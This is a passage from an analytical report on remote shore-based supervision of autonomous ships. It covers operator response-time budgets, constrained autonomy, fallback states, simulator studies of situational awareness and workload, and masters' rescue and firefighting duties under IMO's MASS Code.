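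Disagreement between sensors is useful when the sensors fail in different ways. If radar shows a vessel that AIS and the cameras don't, either there is a fault or a vessel is hiding. Two cameras facing the same low sun will make the same error, so comparing them won't reveal it.

Software can also compare its predictions with what happens. If several ships in a row turn when it expected them to hold course, its model of the traffic is probably wrong. This check is similar to the rule about a navigation mark that fails to appear, and is perhaps the closest software comes to an officer's sense that something is wrong.

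### Problems that the ship does not recognise

All these tests rely on the software's own picture of its surroundings, so they can fail when the sensors miss something. If a small wooden boat has no AIS, returns almost no radar echo and is invisible to the cameras, the sensors agree and the confidence is high. The software finds clear water ahead and sends no referral. A supervisor who waits for referrals will learn of the boat only when the sensors detect it, or later.

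Referring a decision to shore doesn't remove the risk that the automation has misinterpreted the situation. Porathe acknowledges that his alarm screen requires this interpretation to be correct, which won't always be possible. An operator who sees an icon of a ship crossing from port may accept it and decide quickly, even though the other ship is at anchor.

Officers also miss things, and an officer who has mistaken a trawler for a cargo ship feels no doubt and does not call for help. But officers know a great deal that has nothing to do with navigation, so one who sees an orange float and two seagulls may suspect a fishing net, even if nobody taught them to look for seagulls.

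Better referrals alone cannot solve this, so the shore needs other ways to find out about problems the ship doesn't refer. A second program with different sensors can check the first, although it may have been trained on similar data. Other ships and coastal traffic services can call by radio. Operators can also check the ship unprompted, much as the officer of the watch must regularly check that the autopilot is steering the right course. An operator who checks each ship every ten minutes, say, has some chance of noticing the net. But each check takes time from the other ships, and a company that employs only enough people to answer alerts will have nobody free to make these checks.

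### The time budget

How long the operator has to respond to a referral depends on how far away the other ship is and how fast the two are closing. Suppose the container ship must start its manoeuvre by the time the other ship is 2 miles away. If they close at 17 knots, a referral at 6 miles leaves about 14 minutes and a referral at 3 miles leaves about three and a half. The table subtracts the time needed for the steps that must happen first. All the limits and delays are illustrative.

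| | Referral at 6 miles | Referral at 3 miles |
|---|---|---|
| Time until the ships are 2 miles apart | 14 min 8 s | 3 min 32 s |
| Link delay, both ways | 10 s | 10 s |
| Noticing and acknowledging the alert | 1 min | 1 min |
| Building a picture of the situation | 4 min | 4 min |
| Deciding and entering the order | 1 min | 1 min |
| Time left over | 7 min 58 s | None: 2 min 38 s too late |

With these delays, the ship must send the referral before the other ship is within about 3.7 miles. If the operator needs another five minutes to finish something else, that distance rises to 5.2 miles.

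The radio link takes up almost none of the available time, and eliminating its delay would save only ten seconds. The operator spends most of the time working out what is happening. Porathe asks whether an operator needs six seconds or six minutes, and says there is no precise answer. An officer who has been following the encounter from the bridge may need only seconds, but someone who has been busy with another ship probably needs minutes.

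Using the eight spare minutes in the first column also has drawbacks. If the officer on the other ship loses patience and acts under Rule 17, the operator's picture of the situation may be out of date just as it is finished. A later turn must also be larger. Passing one mile apart takes a 19° turn when the ships are 6 miles apart, but a 60° turn when they are 2 miles apart.

It would be better to set the limit in minutes than in miles. If the two ships met head-on at 12 knots each, they would close at 24 knots, and a referral at 6 miles would leave 10 minutes instead of 14.

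Porathe also suggests giving each operator a readiness level, which the ship would use to estimate how long a response will take. The ship could then refer decisions earlier at night, when one person is looking after several ships. This would work only if somebody kept the levels accurate, and an operator who goes to make coffee may not think to update theirs.

Abramowicz-Gerigk and Burciu, in *Situational Awareness in Autonomous Shipping Ship Domain in Remote MASS Operation* (2024), expect remote operators to keep a larger area around the ship clear of traffic than a master on board would, which may give them more time. They base this on prospect theory, the psychological finding that people give losses more weight than equal gains, rather than on tests with operators. The prediction is plausible, but narrow waters have limited room for larger safety zones. In recorded traffic at Bornholmsgat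 in the Baltic, ships over 150 metres long in the traffic lanes have a clear area of about one mile ahead and one mile astern. Abramowicz-Gerigk and Burciu warn that the lanes may be too small if operators keep a larger area clear around many remotely supervised ships.

### Constrained autonomy

A designer can also start with the time a person needs and keep the ship out of situations that would allow less. Rødseth calls this constrained autonomy.

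He divides the situations within the ship's design limits into those that the automation can handle and those that only an operator can. T is the longest time that the operator may take to respond. For any situation s that needs the operator, L(s) is an estimate of how long the ship could safely remain in it with nobody acting. The ship may carry on by itself only while

L(s) > T

for every such situation that could arise from the present one. If the operator has not responded after time T, the ship automatically goes into a "minimum risk condition", which is much like a fallback state in the Code.

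The phrase "could arise" makes this a demanding rule. Suppose the container ship's cameras can pick out a small boat at 1.5 miles, the software may need help to identify it, and the ship must act before the boat is within half a mile. At 12 knots, the ship covers that mile in five minutes, which is less than the 6 minutes 10 seconds that the operator needs in the table above. The operator's response time therefore limits the ship's speed wherever such boats may be present, even if none is in sight. The ship should not be doing 12 knots there, but 9 knots would give the operator enough time, at 6 minutes 40 seconds.

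Rødseth contrasts constrained autonomy with partial autonomy, in which the software may be equally capable but nobody has defined its limits. The operator must then guess how closely to watch the ship, and may have to intervene at short notice. Rødseth says designers should generally avoid partial autonomy. Constrained autonomy would also be easier to test, because designers could leave the rarest cases to people instead of proving that the software can handle them.

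His idea has had some influence. In *Using the operational envelope to make autonomous ships safer*, Fjørtoft and Rødseth (2020) describe the operational envelope as a tool for dividing work between people and automation. They write that people must have enough time to understand the situation and act correctly. *Design for resilient human-system interaction in autonomy*, a study of a shore control centre, assumes that its ships operate in a constrained autonomous mode.

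However, the guarantee depends on an accurate estimate of L. If a ferry turns suddenly, a situation expected to last ten minutes may last two. Rødseth also concedes that his team had not studied whether constrained autonomy helps operators in practice, and that it was not yet clear how easily designers could find the right limits. Limits for detecting objects seem manageable, because engineers can test how far away the cameras recognise a boat of a given size in a given sea. Limits for traffic would have to rely on rougher measures, such as the number of ships nearby.

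Even so, the idea could put a figure on the "ample time" that IMO asks for in the Code. A flag State could require the owner to state T in the concept of operations and to show in tests that real operators can respond within it.

### When nobody answers

Sooner or later a referral will go unanswered. Fire alarms are the only alarms for which IMO specifies in the Code what should happen if nobody acknowledges them. An unacknowledged fire alarm should set off a second alarm at the control station and throughout the ship. The navigation chapter has no similar provision. A ship enters a fallback state when it leaves its operational envelope, but an unanswered referral does not automatically take it outside that envelope. Designers can close this gap by including a maximum response time in the envelope, so that the ship leaves the envelope and the fallback begins if the time runs out.

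The designers must define in advance when the ship enters a fallback state, what it does there and how it recovers, and all of this must be testable. The ship's response should avoid harm to people, other ships, infrastructure and the sea. Depending on the risk assessment, the ship may need more than one independent fallback state available at any time. If it has several, the record attached to its safety certificate should state the order in which it tries them.

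A failed link can have the same result as an absent operator. Chapter 17 of the Code should make such failures rarer:

- The link should keep its full capacity after any single failure.
- If its capacity falls for another reason, the most important data should go first, in an order that the concept of operations sets out.
- The owner should set separate requirements for each phase of the voyage and each mode of operation, so a ship may need a better link in a strait than in mid-ocean.
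- Somebody or something should monitor the link's performance, and the ship should enter a fallback state "when necessary".

A ship navigating itself through empty water might reasonably carry on for a while without a link to shore. But if it loses communication after a security incident, it should enter a fallback state and stay there until it has a secure link again. If attackers get into the control centre, the ship is safer ignoring the people who are usually in charge of it, so there should be a way to cut the centre's connection. The ship would then enter a fallback state or come under control from somewhere else.

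*Human-Automation Interaction for Autonomous Ships* proposes running a copy of the ship's decision software ashore, to show the operator what the ship is probably doing during short interruptions to the link. This should work for a few seconds, but the copy cannot include anything the ship has detected since the link failed. In the crossing encounter, the distance between the ships shrinks by only 0.14 miles in thirty seconds but by 1.4 miles in five minutes. The screen should make it very obvious that it is showing an estimate.

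The designers choose the fallback response in advance. The master would keep some authority over it if the master helped choose it before the voyage or could select a different one for each stretch of water, but the Code does not require either.

### When stopping is dangerous

When nobody answers, a car can often pull over and stop, but Rødseth points out that there is in general no completely safe state for a ship. A ship that stops its engine soon loses the ability to steer, and wind and current keep moving it. Its anchor won't reach the bottom in deep water and may not hold in a storm.

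The cruise ship *Viking Sky* showed the danger in March 2019. Porathe reconstructs the incident from an interim accident report, a government report and press coverage. The ship was off the Norwegian coast in storm-force winds with 1,373 people on board when the diesel generators that powered its propulsion began to shut down because their lubricating oil was low. It drifted towards the rocks, even after dropping both anchors. The crew restarted the first generator after about half an hour, when the ship was about its own length from running aground.

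The shutdowns were automatic and meant to protect the engines, and apparently nobody was asked whether this was a good place to stop. Sheltered water was only about half an hour away. Porathe would have given the crew a button to postpone the shutdown, even at the risk of serious damage. The crew would have had time to use it, since eight minutes passed between the afternoon's first alarm and the first shutdown, and another 13 before the ship lost all power. A ship with no crew would also have had nobody on board to restart the generators by hand.

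Stopping in traffic creates a different danger. A ship 2 miles behind the container ship and doing 18 knots will catch up in 20 minutes if the container ship is doing 12 knots, but in less than seven if it has stopped. The officer on the overtaking ship must notice the change before reacting to it. Under COLREG, a vessel "not under command" shows two red lights at night or two black balls by day, but the term covers only ships that exceptional circumstances have made unable to manoeuvre. A ship that has stopped because nobody answered can probably still manoeuvre, and if so, it isn't entitled to the signal and must keep following the ordinary rules.

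The ship's best response depends on where it is. It might leave a traffic lane before slowing down, anchor in a sheltered bay or continue along its route at reduced speed. But the software then has to choose between these responses in a situation it referred to shore because it could not resolve it. Designers can make the choice easier by assigning a response to each stretch of the route in advance, so that the software needs only the ship's position. This would be less flexible but much easier for a master to check before departure.

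### Several ships at once

The time budget above assumes that the operator has only one ship to handle. Suppose that three ships send referrals at once, each from a crossing encounter at 6 miles, and that each referral takes the operator 6 minutes 10 seconds. The first ship gets its answer with eight minutes to spare. The second gets one after 12 minutes 20 seconds, which is still in time. The third would wait 18 and a half minutes, more than four minutes too long, so it would already have gone into its fallback state or chosen a manoeuvre by itself.

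According to Porathe, MUNIN, a European research project on unmanned ships, envisaged one operator watching six ships on the open ocean and fewer in difficult waters. If each ship sent a referral every four hours on average, at random times, and each referral took six minutes to handle, the operator would spend about nine minutes of each hour on referrals. About 15 per cent of new referrals would arrive while the operator was dealing with another. That might be acceptable if most referrals were not urgent.

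But referrals will tend to come in clusters. Ships may share a fault, and a bank of fog can put several ships' cameras outside their design domain within minutes of each other. In an opinion article in *The MASS Code*, Ramidi (2026) argues that companies should staff for the worst demand they can credibly expect, not the average workload. He is surely right, but this weakens the business case for shore control, because most operators would have little to do on most days.

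Under the Code, a screen that shows alerts from several ships should be able to sort them by ship and pass those for selected ships to another desk. The system should also help operators judge which alert is most urgent. For collision avoidance, the best order would usually be by the time left to act, since an older referral may be able to wait longer than a new one.

Passing an alert to another desk works only if someone is there to take it, and the new operator has to work out the ship's situation from scratch. Switching between ships can also cause mistakes. Abramowicz-Gerigk and Burciu warn that an operator who watches several ships through instruments, without feeling how any of them responds, may misjudge one because of what another has just done. A loaded tanker and a half-empty container ship can look much the same on a screen, but the tanker may travel much further after the same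 order to slow down.

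## Can a person ashore grasp the situation and take over in time?

The time budget for a referral allowed an illustrative four minutes for understanding the situation, more than for all the other steps combined. For more than a decade, researchers have tested how well people in simulated control rooms understand a situation and how quickly they act on it. Most of these experiments are small, and some of their results conflict.

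### Perceiving, understanding and projecting

IMO's Code defines situational awareness as having three levels, perceiving, understanding and projecting, and closely follows a definition that Mica Endsley, an American engineer, gave in 1988. In the crossing encounter, the operator perceives a ship to the north-east and some faint echoes to starboard. She or he understands that the container ship must give way and that the echoes lie where it would turn. The operator then projects that the other ship's officer will lose patience in a few minutes if nothing changes.

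An operator who has just turned to the screen can see what is around the ship and understand the situation fairly quickly if the display is good. Predicting what will happen next is harder, because it depends partly on how the traffic has behaved over the past quarter of an hour.

People who only monitor a system tend to lose awareness at all three levels. An officer who orders a turn sees how the ship responds and corrects any wrong idea about the wind or current, but a supervisor who never gives an order can hold the same wrong idea for hours. Researchers call such a person "out of the loop".

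*Enhancing operator situational awareness through enhanced design of Shore Control Centre interface* (Arholm, 2019), a master's thesis based on an experiment at the Dutch institute MARIN, reviews older research on monitoring. In 1950, Mackworth had people watch a clock that occasionally skipped a second, and their performance fell sharply after half an hour. In 1993, May, Molloy and Parasuraman found that the more reliable an automatic system was, the less often people detected its failures. Improving an autonomous ship's software may therefore make its supervisor worse at spotting the faults that remain. In a maritime experiment with 12 people in 2018, Pazouki and colleagues found that all but one of those without special training missed a failure that set off no alarm.

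The supervisor's confidence in their own grasp of the situation also matters. Abramowicz-Gerigk and Burciu reproduce a table by Endsley and Selcon in which the worst combination is poor awareness with high confidence. A supervisor with poor awareness and low confidence will probably delay, which at sea can mean slowing the ship down, and the result is usually satisfactory.

### What the control room lacks

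Seafarers have a feel for how their ship is moving and will respond, which researchers call "ship sense". It comes from the rolling and pitching of the deck, the slam of the bow into waves, the sound of the engine and the view from the bridge. According to *Advancing maritime technology* (2024), Yoshida and colleagues found in 2020 that people get most of this information by sight, followed by balance, the sense of temperature, hearing and smell.

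Cameras can restore much of what an operator ashore is missing, although a screen rarely matches the view from a row of bridge windows. Microphones can carry the sound, but motion is harder to convey. An officer on the bridge notices without trying that the ship has begun to roll more heavily, while a remote operator needs a reason to check a number on a screen. In the 2025 doctoral thesis *Investigating decision-making in human-machine teams*, Lynch argues that losing such physical cues makes operators more dependent on the technology. If a sensor fails on an ordinary ship, the officer may notice that its reading disagrees with the view outside, but an operator ashore may have only another sensor to compare it with.

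But adding more readings to the screen can overload the operator. Arholm describes a 2014 study in which Porathe, Prison and Man interviewed six bridge officers and collected 165 pieces of information that an operator ashore might need for one ship. An operator monitoring six ships might need 990.

### The first shore control trials

MUNIN, the European project on unmanned ships, labels its ratios of six ships per operator and 30 ships per supervisor as assumptions in a presentation on its shore control centre. Arholm points out that the project's final report did not explain how it had chosen or tested the figure of six, and marked its results as inconclusive.

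The project ran trials with six simulated ships per operator. For *From desk to field*, Man, Lundh and colleagues (2015) recruited four master mariners and a ship's engineer for two days. The mariners took turns as operator and captain. The operator had a dashboard for each ship, with nine panels that showed green, yellow or red flags. The five scenarios were two engine faults, another ship breaking COLREG, heavy weather, and a precise passage through a channel to an anchorage.

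One operator missed an alarm because he was concentrating on something else. Others saw alarms but could not verify what was happening. One participant complained that "here we don't feel the wave, the sound of the engines". Some alarm limits also left operators too little time to react.

Man and colleagues describe the captain as the weakest link in the team's awareness. In the collision scenario, the operator thought he could handle the other ship himself and, as he later admitted, called the captain late. The captain then had to make the final decision while still learning about the situation from the operator and the shared displays. The operator called for help sooner with an engine fault, which he knew was beyond his competence and for which he had standing orders. The researchers found no equivalent rule for when to call the captain, so a company could probably avoid part of this problem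 by writing one.

The trial had only five participants, each with about two hours of preparation, and some of the software was unfinished. The participants also did not run the same scenarios on a ship's bridge, so the trial can't show that they would have done better there.

Man, Weber and colleagues (2018), in *Human factor issues during remote ship monitoring tasks*, added remote supervision to a fully developed bridge system and tested it with six people. They still found slow decisions, too much trust in the automation and a loss of ship sense. The sample was again tiny, but the result makes it harder to blame faulty software for all the problems in the earlier trial.

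### Several ships at once

To test the effect of the number of ships, Arholm assigned 13 men with some navigation experience to watch one, three or six simulated ships in four half-hour sessions. The first session was uneventful, to build their trust in the automation. The other three each included an incident: a ship that broke the collision regulations (COLREG), a vessel that suddenly appeared on the chart, or a rudder failure. The control room had no audible alarms because MARIN did not want participants to rely on them.

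| | One ship | Three ships | Six ships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Awareness, self-rated (lower is better) | 1.82 | 2.55 | 2.61 |
| Workload, self-rated (lower is lighter) | 1.80 | 2.58 | 2.66 |
| Average reaction time | 37 s | 25 s | 52 s |
| Average closest distance, session 2 | 0.50 miles | 0.69 miles | 0.58 miles |
| Average closest distance, session 3 | 0.11 miles | 0.03 miles | 0.02 miles |
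| Average closest distance, session 4 | 0.29 miles | 0.72 miles | 0.35 miles |

The number of ships accounted for about 47 per cent of the variation in self-rated awareness and 51 per cent in workload. A standard correction for small samples lowers these figures to about 35 and 40 per cent, which are still large effects. Arholm concludes that the control room did not support awareness of more than one ship. But only the difference between one ship and six was statistically significant, so his data don't establish that three ships are too many.

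The more objective measures gave less clear results. Neither reaction time nor passing distance differed significantly between the groups, and the people with three ships had the fastest average reactions. In the third session, all three groups did badly. The six-ship group passed the other vessel at an average distance of about 37 metres, a near-collision for medium-sized cargo ships.

The self-ratings are also a poor guide to safety. Participants who felt well informed thought they had performed well, but Arholm found no significant link between how aware they felt and how far they stayed from the other vessel. Participants' opinions of the system matter for its design, but an authority should not license an operator for six ships just because they feel comfortable with six.

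A larger experiment gives stronger evidence that extra ships make operators worse. Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024), in *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, tested 32 people at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU). Each participant dealt with two critical events. In the first, called a handover, the automation detected the problem and passed control to the participant. In the second, called a takeover, the participant had to notice the problem and take control unprompted. Veitch and colleagues varied five things:

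- the participant's background, as a navigator or a gamer
- 5 or 30 minutes of passive monitoring beforehand
- one ship or three
- 20 or 60 seconds in which to act
- the presence or absence of a decision support system.

Participants in the Norwegian study performed worse with three ships than with one, which conflicts with the fast reactions of Arholm's three-ship group. Arholm had only four people per group, so chance is the more likely explanation, and the Norwegian result deserves more weight. Another possible explanation is that a person with a single quiet ship has too little to do and loses focus, so a moderate load helps. Arholm saw a hint of this in the passing distances.

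### Long quiet watches

In the Norwegian experiment, the length of the wait affected boredom but had only a minor effect on performance. In an earlier account of the experiment, however, Veitch, Alsos and Cheng (2023) reported that the length of monitoring did influence performance in combination with time pressure.

The design makes such combined effects hard to estimate. Five factors with two settings each give 32 combinations, and the study had 32 participants. The effect of one factor can be estimated by comparing sixteen people with sixteen others, but examining two factors together divides the participants into four groups of eight. Relying much on either version's account of how the factors interact would be unwise.

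The experiment also lasted just half an hour. Mackworth's participants were only beginning to fail after that time, and an operator ashore might work for eight hours. We therefore can't tell from it whether an operator would notice a drifting fishing net at four in the morning, in the sixth hour of an uneventful shift.

MUNIN's proposed routine would have kept the operator busier. According to Arholm, the operator was to check each of the six ships closely for five minutes, then watch all of them passively for 30. In this one-hour cycle, each ship would go 55 minutes between close checks. The crossing encounter takes 21 minutes to go from 6 miles to a collision, so it could begin and end between two checks. The routine might prevent boredom, but the operator would still rely on a general scan, or on an alert, to notice most encounters.

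### Decision support

Participants in the Norwegian experiment did worse without a decision support system, but the comparison does not show how the system helped. It might have directed attention to the right ship, recommended a good manoeuvre or explained the situation. The difference matters for command because a supervisor who accepts recommendations without understanding them will get good results only as long as the software is right.

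Aviation research suggests a real danger that people will rely too much on automation, even when warned not to. In 1999, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave some participants in a simulated flight task an automated aid and told them during training not to trust it completely. When the aid failed, they made errors because they relied on it too much, and overall they did worse than participants who had no aid.

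Aids that filter information can also make faults harder to notice. *Advancing maritime technology* tested two displays with sixteen marine engineers, who monitored a simulated engine room remotely in four runs of nine and a half minutes. One display showed every reading, and the other showed the most important ones and kept the rest behind a click. With the full display, the engineers detected two of the four types of fault more often and significantly faster. They also understood the state of the engine better in one pair of runs.

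In another pair of runs, however, engineers using the filtered display were less likely to misremember what a reading had been before the fault. Its designers still think showing only a few critical readings is a promising way to simplify a screen, and they attribute much of the trouble to the effort of opening the hidden ones. For a navigator, the equivalent would be an alert that showed only the ship most likely to collide and hid the fishing boats beyond it. A recommendation should probably appear beside the complete traffic picture, even though that picture takes longer to read.

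None of these experiments compares giving operators only a recommendation with giving them the reasons as well. A useful experiment would show half the operators only "turn 30° to starboard", show the other half the reasons too, and make the advice wrong in some encounters. If the reasons didn't help operators reject the wrong turns, reading them would only use up time.

### Experience at sea

Seagoing experience helped less in the Norwegian experiment than a seafarer might expect. Both the gamers and the navigators had skills that transferred to the control room, and neither group was better overall. The earlier version reported that gamers had an advantage in some combinations of conditions, but that finding is also weakened by the small groups.

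Other evidence on how experience affects trust in automation is mixed. Arholm cites a 1994 study in which Riley found that pilots relied on automation more than students did, even when the task had nothing to do with flying. Abramowicz-Gerigk and Burciu believe that long service as a master usually makes people trust individual decision aids less. Both could be right if people's trust in each kind of automation depends on how well it has served them. A master who has seen many false radar echoes may doubt the radar yet accept an autopilot without thinking.

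The experiment tested short interventions in a simulator, where quick use of a screen is a large part of the task, so it does not show that a good gamer could be in charge of a ship. Participants did not have to judge whether a storm made the whole voyage unwise, or agree a manoeuvre by radio with a worried officer. Experience is likely to matter most for such decisions, especially when good seamanship requires more than following the written rules.

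### How fast people take over

"Takeover time" can refer to several different quantities. Arholm measured reaction times, which averaged 16, 65 and 55 seconds in the three sessions with incidents, but these don't show how long it takes to solve a problem. In the Norwegian experiment, Veitch and colleagues set the time available. People performed worse with 20 seconds than with 60, but this doesn't show that 60 seconds is enough.

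In *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover* (2025), Wróbel, Formela and colleagues used expert knowledge to examine how long an operator needs to take control safely. They argue that nobody can return to active control at once, and cite studies suggesting that someone already in the control room needs about 20 seconds or more.

In the crossing encounter, the ships cover only about 0.1 miles in 20 seconds and 0.3 miles in 60. An operator who could take over that fast would hardly need an early referral. But these short times mark when a person begins to respond, often to a simple event. They leave out much of the work in the earlier example, such as calling the other ship to ask about the faint echoes.

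### The case for supervising from shore

A fair comparison is between shore operators and real bridge crews, who also get tired, lose concentration and make mistakes. The best-known argument for moving supervision ashore is that staff could go home and sleep. In Rotterdam Maritime Capital's *Remote sailing with less crew*, a company with four remotely controllable inland vessels explains that shore operators can navigate while the captain rests. This is plausible, but it comes from a promoter of the technology, and a watchkeeper still has to be on the bridge. MUNIN's more ambitious idea was to pass ships between control centres around the world so that everybody worked in daylight. That would reduce night work but add handovers, each of which requires a new operator to grasp the situation from scratch.

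Specialists are easier to gather in a building than on a small ship. The MUNIN trial gives some support for this, since the operator could call an engineer when an engine failed. MARIN has also tested remote technical support in a naval exercise that linked several simulators. It reports that workload fell, by both participants' own ratings and physiological measures, and that coordination and mission performance improved. However, the specialists in that exercise assisted people at sea, so the result supports adding a shore team to a crew more clearly than replacing the crew with one.

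Another argument is that a control centre can have more data than a bridge, because it can combine the ship's sensors with coastal radar and information from other ships in the fleet. The engine-room experiment suggests that people can benefit from a fuller display, at least when its readings are well organised. But satellite links can carry much of the same data to a conventional bridge, where the crew can also look out of the windows.

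The argument from human error is the hardest to assess. Breaches of COLREG were the largest contributing factor in the 513 collisions mentioned earlier, and Arholm cites a 2017 paper in which Wróbel and colleagues claim that autonomous vessels would have had fewer accidents than manned ones did. But accident reports record crews' failures and seldom the times a crew noticed a fault and fixed it. If software prevents a hundred crew errors but misses a hundred faults that a crew would have fixed, the sea is no safer. Even if the software does reduce accidents, that supports autonomy but does little to show whether its supervisor should be on the ship or ashore.

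The argument for shore operators is therefore strongest when they serve as extra help. No controlled comparison has yet shown that a rested operator ashore supervises an autonomous ship better than an ordinary officer would from its bridge.

### What simulators leave out

Arholm's participants faced three incidents in two hours, and those in the Norwegian experiment faced two. Volunteers in a simulator know that the researchers have probably planned an incident. An operator overseeing a mature autonomous ship might go weeks without a serious event, and would have much more reason to stop expecting one. The operator's skills may also fade over those weeks, which a half-hour session cannot measure.

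A simulated collision also hurts nobody, while real danger may sharpen an operator's attention, or make them freeze or call the captain too late. Most of these differences make simulator results look too good. An exception is that the participants in the MUNIN trial had far less practice than a licensed operator would have, and professional training might remove some of their mistakes.

Newer research has not closed these gaps. Man and Persson, who study control centres for electric ferries, observe that much of the work is still conceptual or based on simulation. Ocean Autonomy's *Situation awareness by design* describes a Norwegian project that aims to apply such research to control rooms for everyday use.

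Evidence has also begun to come from real shifts. Workboat365's *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone* reports that the Norwegian company Massterly received approval to operate one vessel from shore in July 2025 and two per operator that October. In February 2026 it began a trial with three vessels per operator, with crews still on the bridges. A log of what the shore operator missed and the crew caught would be more useful than another small simulator study. But the crews make the trial easier for the operator, because someone on board can act while the person ashore is still reading the screen.

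### How many ships, and how much warning

The evidence best supports one ship per operator wherever the operator may have to take over at short notice. Two or three might be reasonable in open water if a colleague who has been following the same ships is free to take one. Veitch and colleagues' results suggest that performance will suffer with three, so the company would need to show that the ships can tolerate slower or poorer responses. There is no good evidence for giving one operator six ships.

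The limit on the number of ships is harder to set for a master who has operators to watch them. Such a master could be responsible for more ships than he or she can personally follow, but calling the master late can cause problems, as it did for the captain in the MUNIN trial. The number of ships that might need the master's decision at the same moment matters more than the total number being monitored.

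Arholm's data allow a rough estimate of the warning time. In the session with the most variable reactions, the average was 55 seconds and the standard deviation was 76. Adding two standard deviations to the average, to cover most of the slow responses, gives about three and a half minutes. Using this in place of the one minute for noticing an alert raises the earlier time budget from 6 minutes 10 seconds to a little over eight and a half minutes. An audible alarm would shorten the total, but the four minutes for building a picture of the situation are still a guess, and reactions may be slower on real watches, which are duller than experiments.

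Ten minutes therefore seems a sensible minimum for a referral to an operator with one ship, until better measurements exist. An operator who might be halfway through another referral needs almost fifteen minutes. In the crossing encounter, where the ships close at 17 knots, the container ship would then have to refer the decision when the other ship was about 6.2 miles away, slightly before the example began. That is feasible if the other ship is large and has a clear radar echo.

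Ten minutes' warning is not feasible at normal speed for the small boat in the earlier example, because the cameras can pick it out only one mile before the container ship must act. The ship would have to slow to 6 knots, half its normal speed, wherever such boats may be present. Few owners would accept that on a sixty-mile route. The likely alternative is to let the software avoid small boats by itself. The person ashore would then have the least control in the encounters where the people in the other vessel are most vulnerable.

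## Which of a master's other duties can be done from shore?

Avoiding collisions is only part of a master's job. *Competences for MASS ROC Operators*, a study for the EU's maritime safety agency (EMSA), covers paperwork, cargo, engineering, maintenance and emergencies as well as navigation. Software that avoids small boats by itself will sometimes fail, and the master may then have to rescue people from a boat the ship has hit.

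Under paragraph 14.2.2.2 of the Code, remote operators should not be given any task that they cannot carry out safely and effectively from the ROC, or that the flag State has decided somebody must do on board. On a ship with a small crew, the crew does these tasks. A ship should not sail without a crew unless its equipment makes these tasks possible from shore.

### The duty to rescue

Article 98 of UNCLOS requires every flag State to make its masters help anyone they find at sea in danger of being lost. A master who learns that people elsewhere are in distress must go to their rescue "with all possible speed", as far as can reasonably be expected. Neither duty applies if carrying it out would seriously endanger the ship, its crew or its passengers. SOLAS places a similar duty directly on the master. In the 1999 text that the Nippon Foundation reproduces, a master who decides not to go must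 record the reason in the logbook. In 2004 IMO added a duty to treat survivors humanely, within the ship's capabilities.

Halog's *(No) Help in Sight?* recounts that a 1910 convention already bound masters to help everybody in danger at sea, "even though an enemy". In the UK, a master who breaches the SOLAS duty can go to prison for up to two years, according to the Cranston Inquiry's *Legal Framework* (2025). The offence applies to whoever is master, so it would probably still apply to a master on shore.

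The exception for serious danger also covers fewer cases when a ship has no crew. A master at sea may refuse to take twenty sailors into a storm to search for two people, but a master ashore risks only the ship, its cargo and any survivors already on board.

In 2024, an IMO working group wanted more discussion of whether crewless ships should have to give only "limited assistance" to people in distress. IMRF, the international federation of sea rescue organisations, objected that rescue far from land depends on merchant ships because few dedicated rescue vessels operate there. MarineLink's *Autonomous Ships Must Have Search and Rescue Capabilities* (2025) reports that IMO decided in June 2025 that crewless ships should be able to assist.

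Under chapter 21 of the Code, the ship and its ROC should have a ship-specific plan that enables the master to help people in distress. Any rescue equipment on board should be safe to use without a crew. Survivors should have somewhere safe to stay until they reach land, with information and a way to talk to the ROC. In the draft that Halog studied, the provisions on equipment and shelter were only expected ways of meeting a requirement, but IMO made them requirements in the final text.

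IMO leaves flag States to decide what equipment the ship should carry and how many people it should be able to shelter. A flag State may even agree to waive the chapter, but the duties in UNCLOS and SOLAS would still apply.

### People in the water

Suppose the container ship is in open water at night when its thermal camera detects the heads of four people half a mile ahead, whose fishing boat has sunk. At 12 knots, the ship will reach them in two and a half minutes. In the earlier time budget, the remote operator needed 6 minutes 10 seconds to answer a referral, and by then the ship would be 0.7 miles past them. The software should therefore mark the position, steer clear of the people and slow down before anyone ashore has replied.

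After that, the master can do a good deal from shore. The master can give the coastguard the position, ask for a helicopter, call nearby ships and put a doctor on the line. The remote operator can bring the ship back, place it so the hull shelters the swimmers from the wind, and stop the propeller before they come close. If the ship has the equipment, the operator can also light the water, release a liferaft and give instructions over a loudspeaker.

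Getting people out of the water is harder. Two of the swimmers climb a net to a door low in the hull and find a heated room with food, water and a telephone to the ROC. Halog considers such arrangements technically feasible. But another swimmer is too cold to grip the net, and the last is unconscious. On a crewed ship, a sailor might climb down and put a sling around them. The master ashore needs a powered cradle that an operator can guide by camera and that can lift helpless people in waves. Even if it works, only the two swimmers who climbed out can try to revive the unconscious one. Halog accepts that a crewless ship cannot provide care by trained medical staff.

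According to Halog, some lawyers argue that the law should expect less of a ship with no one aboard, because nobody can reasonably expect it to perform a rescue. He replies that a duty to rescue implies a duty to prepare for one, so an owner cannot leave out the ladder and the shelter to save money and then use their absence as a defence.

Halog is right about this. The exception suits a ship that is several days away when others are much closer, but not one whose owner chose to build it without the means to rescue people. That doesn't mean a crewless ship must match a crewed one in every respect. Crewed cargo ships also struggle to lift people up their high sides, and even the duty to treat rescued people humanely depends on what the ship can do. A fair minimum would be equipment that can recover an unconscious person, because cold water soon leaves many people unable to climb.

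In *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control*, Neves da Luz uses "capability gap" for cases in which a master has a responsibility but not the means to carry it out. A master could be prosecuted for failing to perform a rescue that the ship's design had made impossible. The SOLAS duty to assist applies only to a master who is in a position to do so, which should be a defence, but it would be better to find such gaps in an exercise than in a real rescue. Neves da Luz wants IMO's trial phase to include rescues in which survivors must use the equipment and shelter with no crew to help them.

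### Fire and flooding

On a crewless ship, the master has to fight a fire by remote control. Under chapter 20 of the Code, independent devices, such as a smoke detector and a camera, should detect and confirm the fire. People at the ROC should then be able to locate the source, follow the smoke, check the temperature in neighbouring spaces and switch each extinguishing system on or off. A fire in a compartment that has no direct link to the ship's controls should not put the ship into a fallback state.

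Having no crew removes one delay in fighting an engine-room fire. Many engine rooms have a system that fills the space with carbon dioxide, which can kill anyone inside, so a crew must account for everybody before using it. With nobody on board, the master can release the gas as soon as the fire is confirmed.

A master ashore can fight a fire only with the ship's fixed equipment, where the designers put it. Sailors on board can also cool a hot wall with a hose, pull burning material apart or notice that a fire has restarted behind a panel. Once the extinguishing gas has run out, a master ashore can do little except keep the compartment closed and call for help. IMO expects the company to have procedures for sending information to outside firefighters, who may be hours away.

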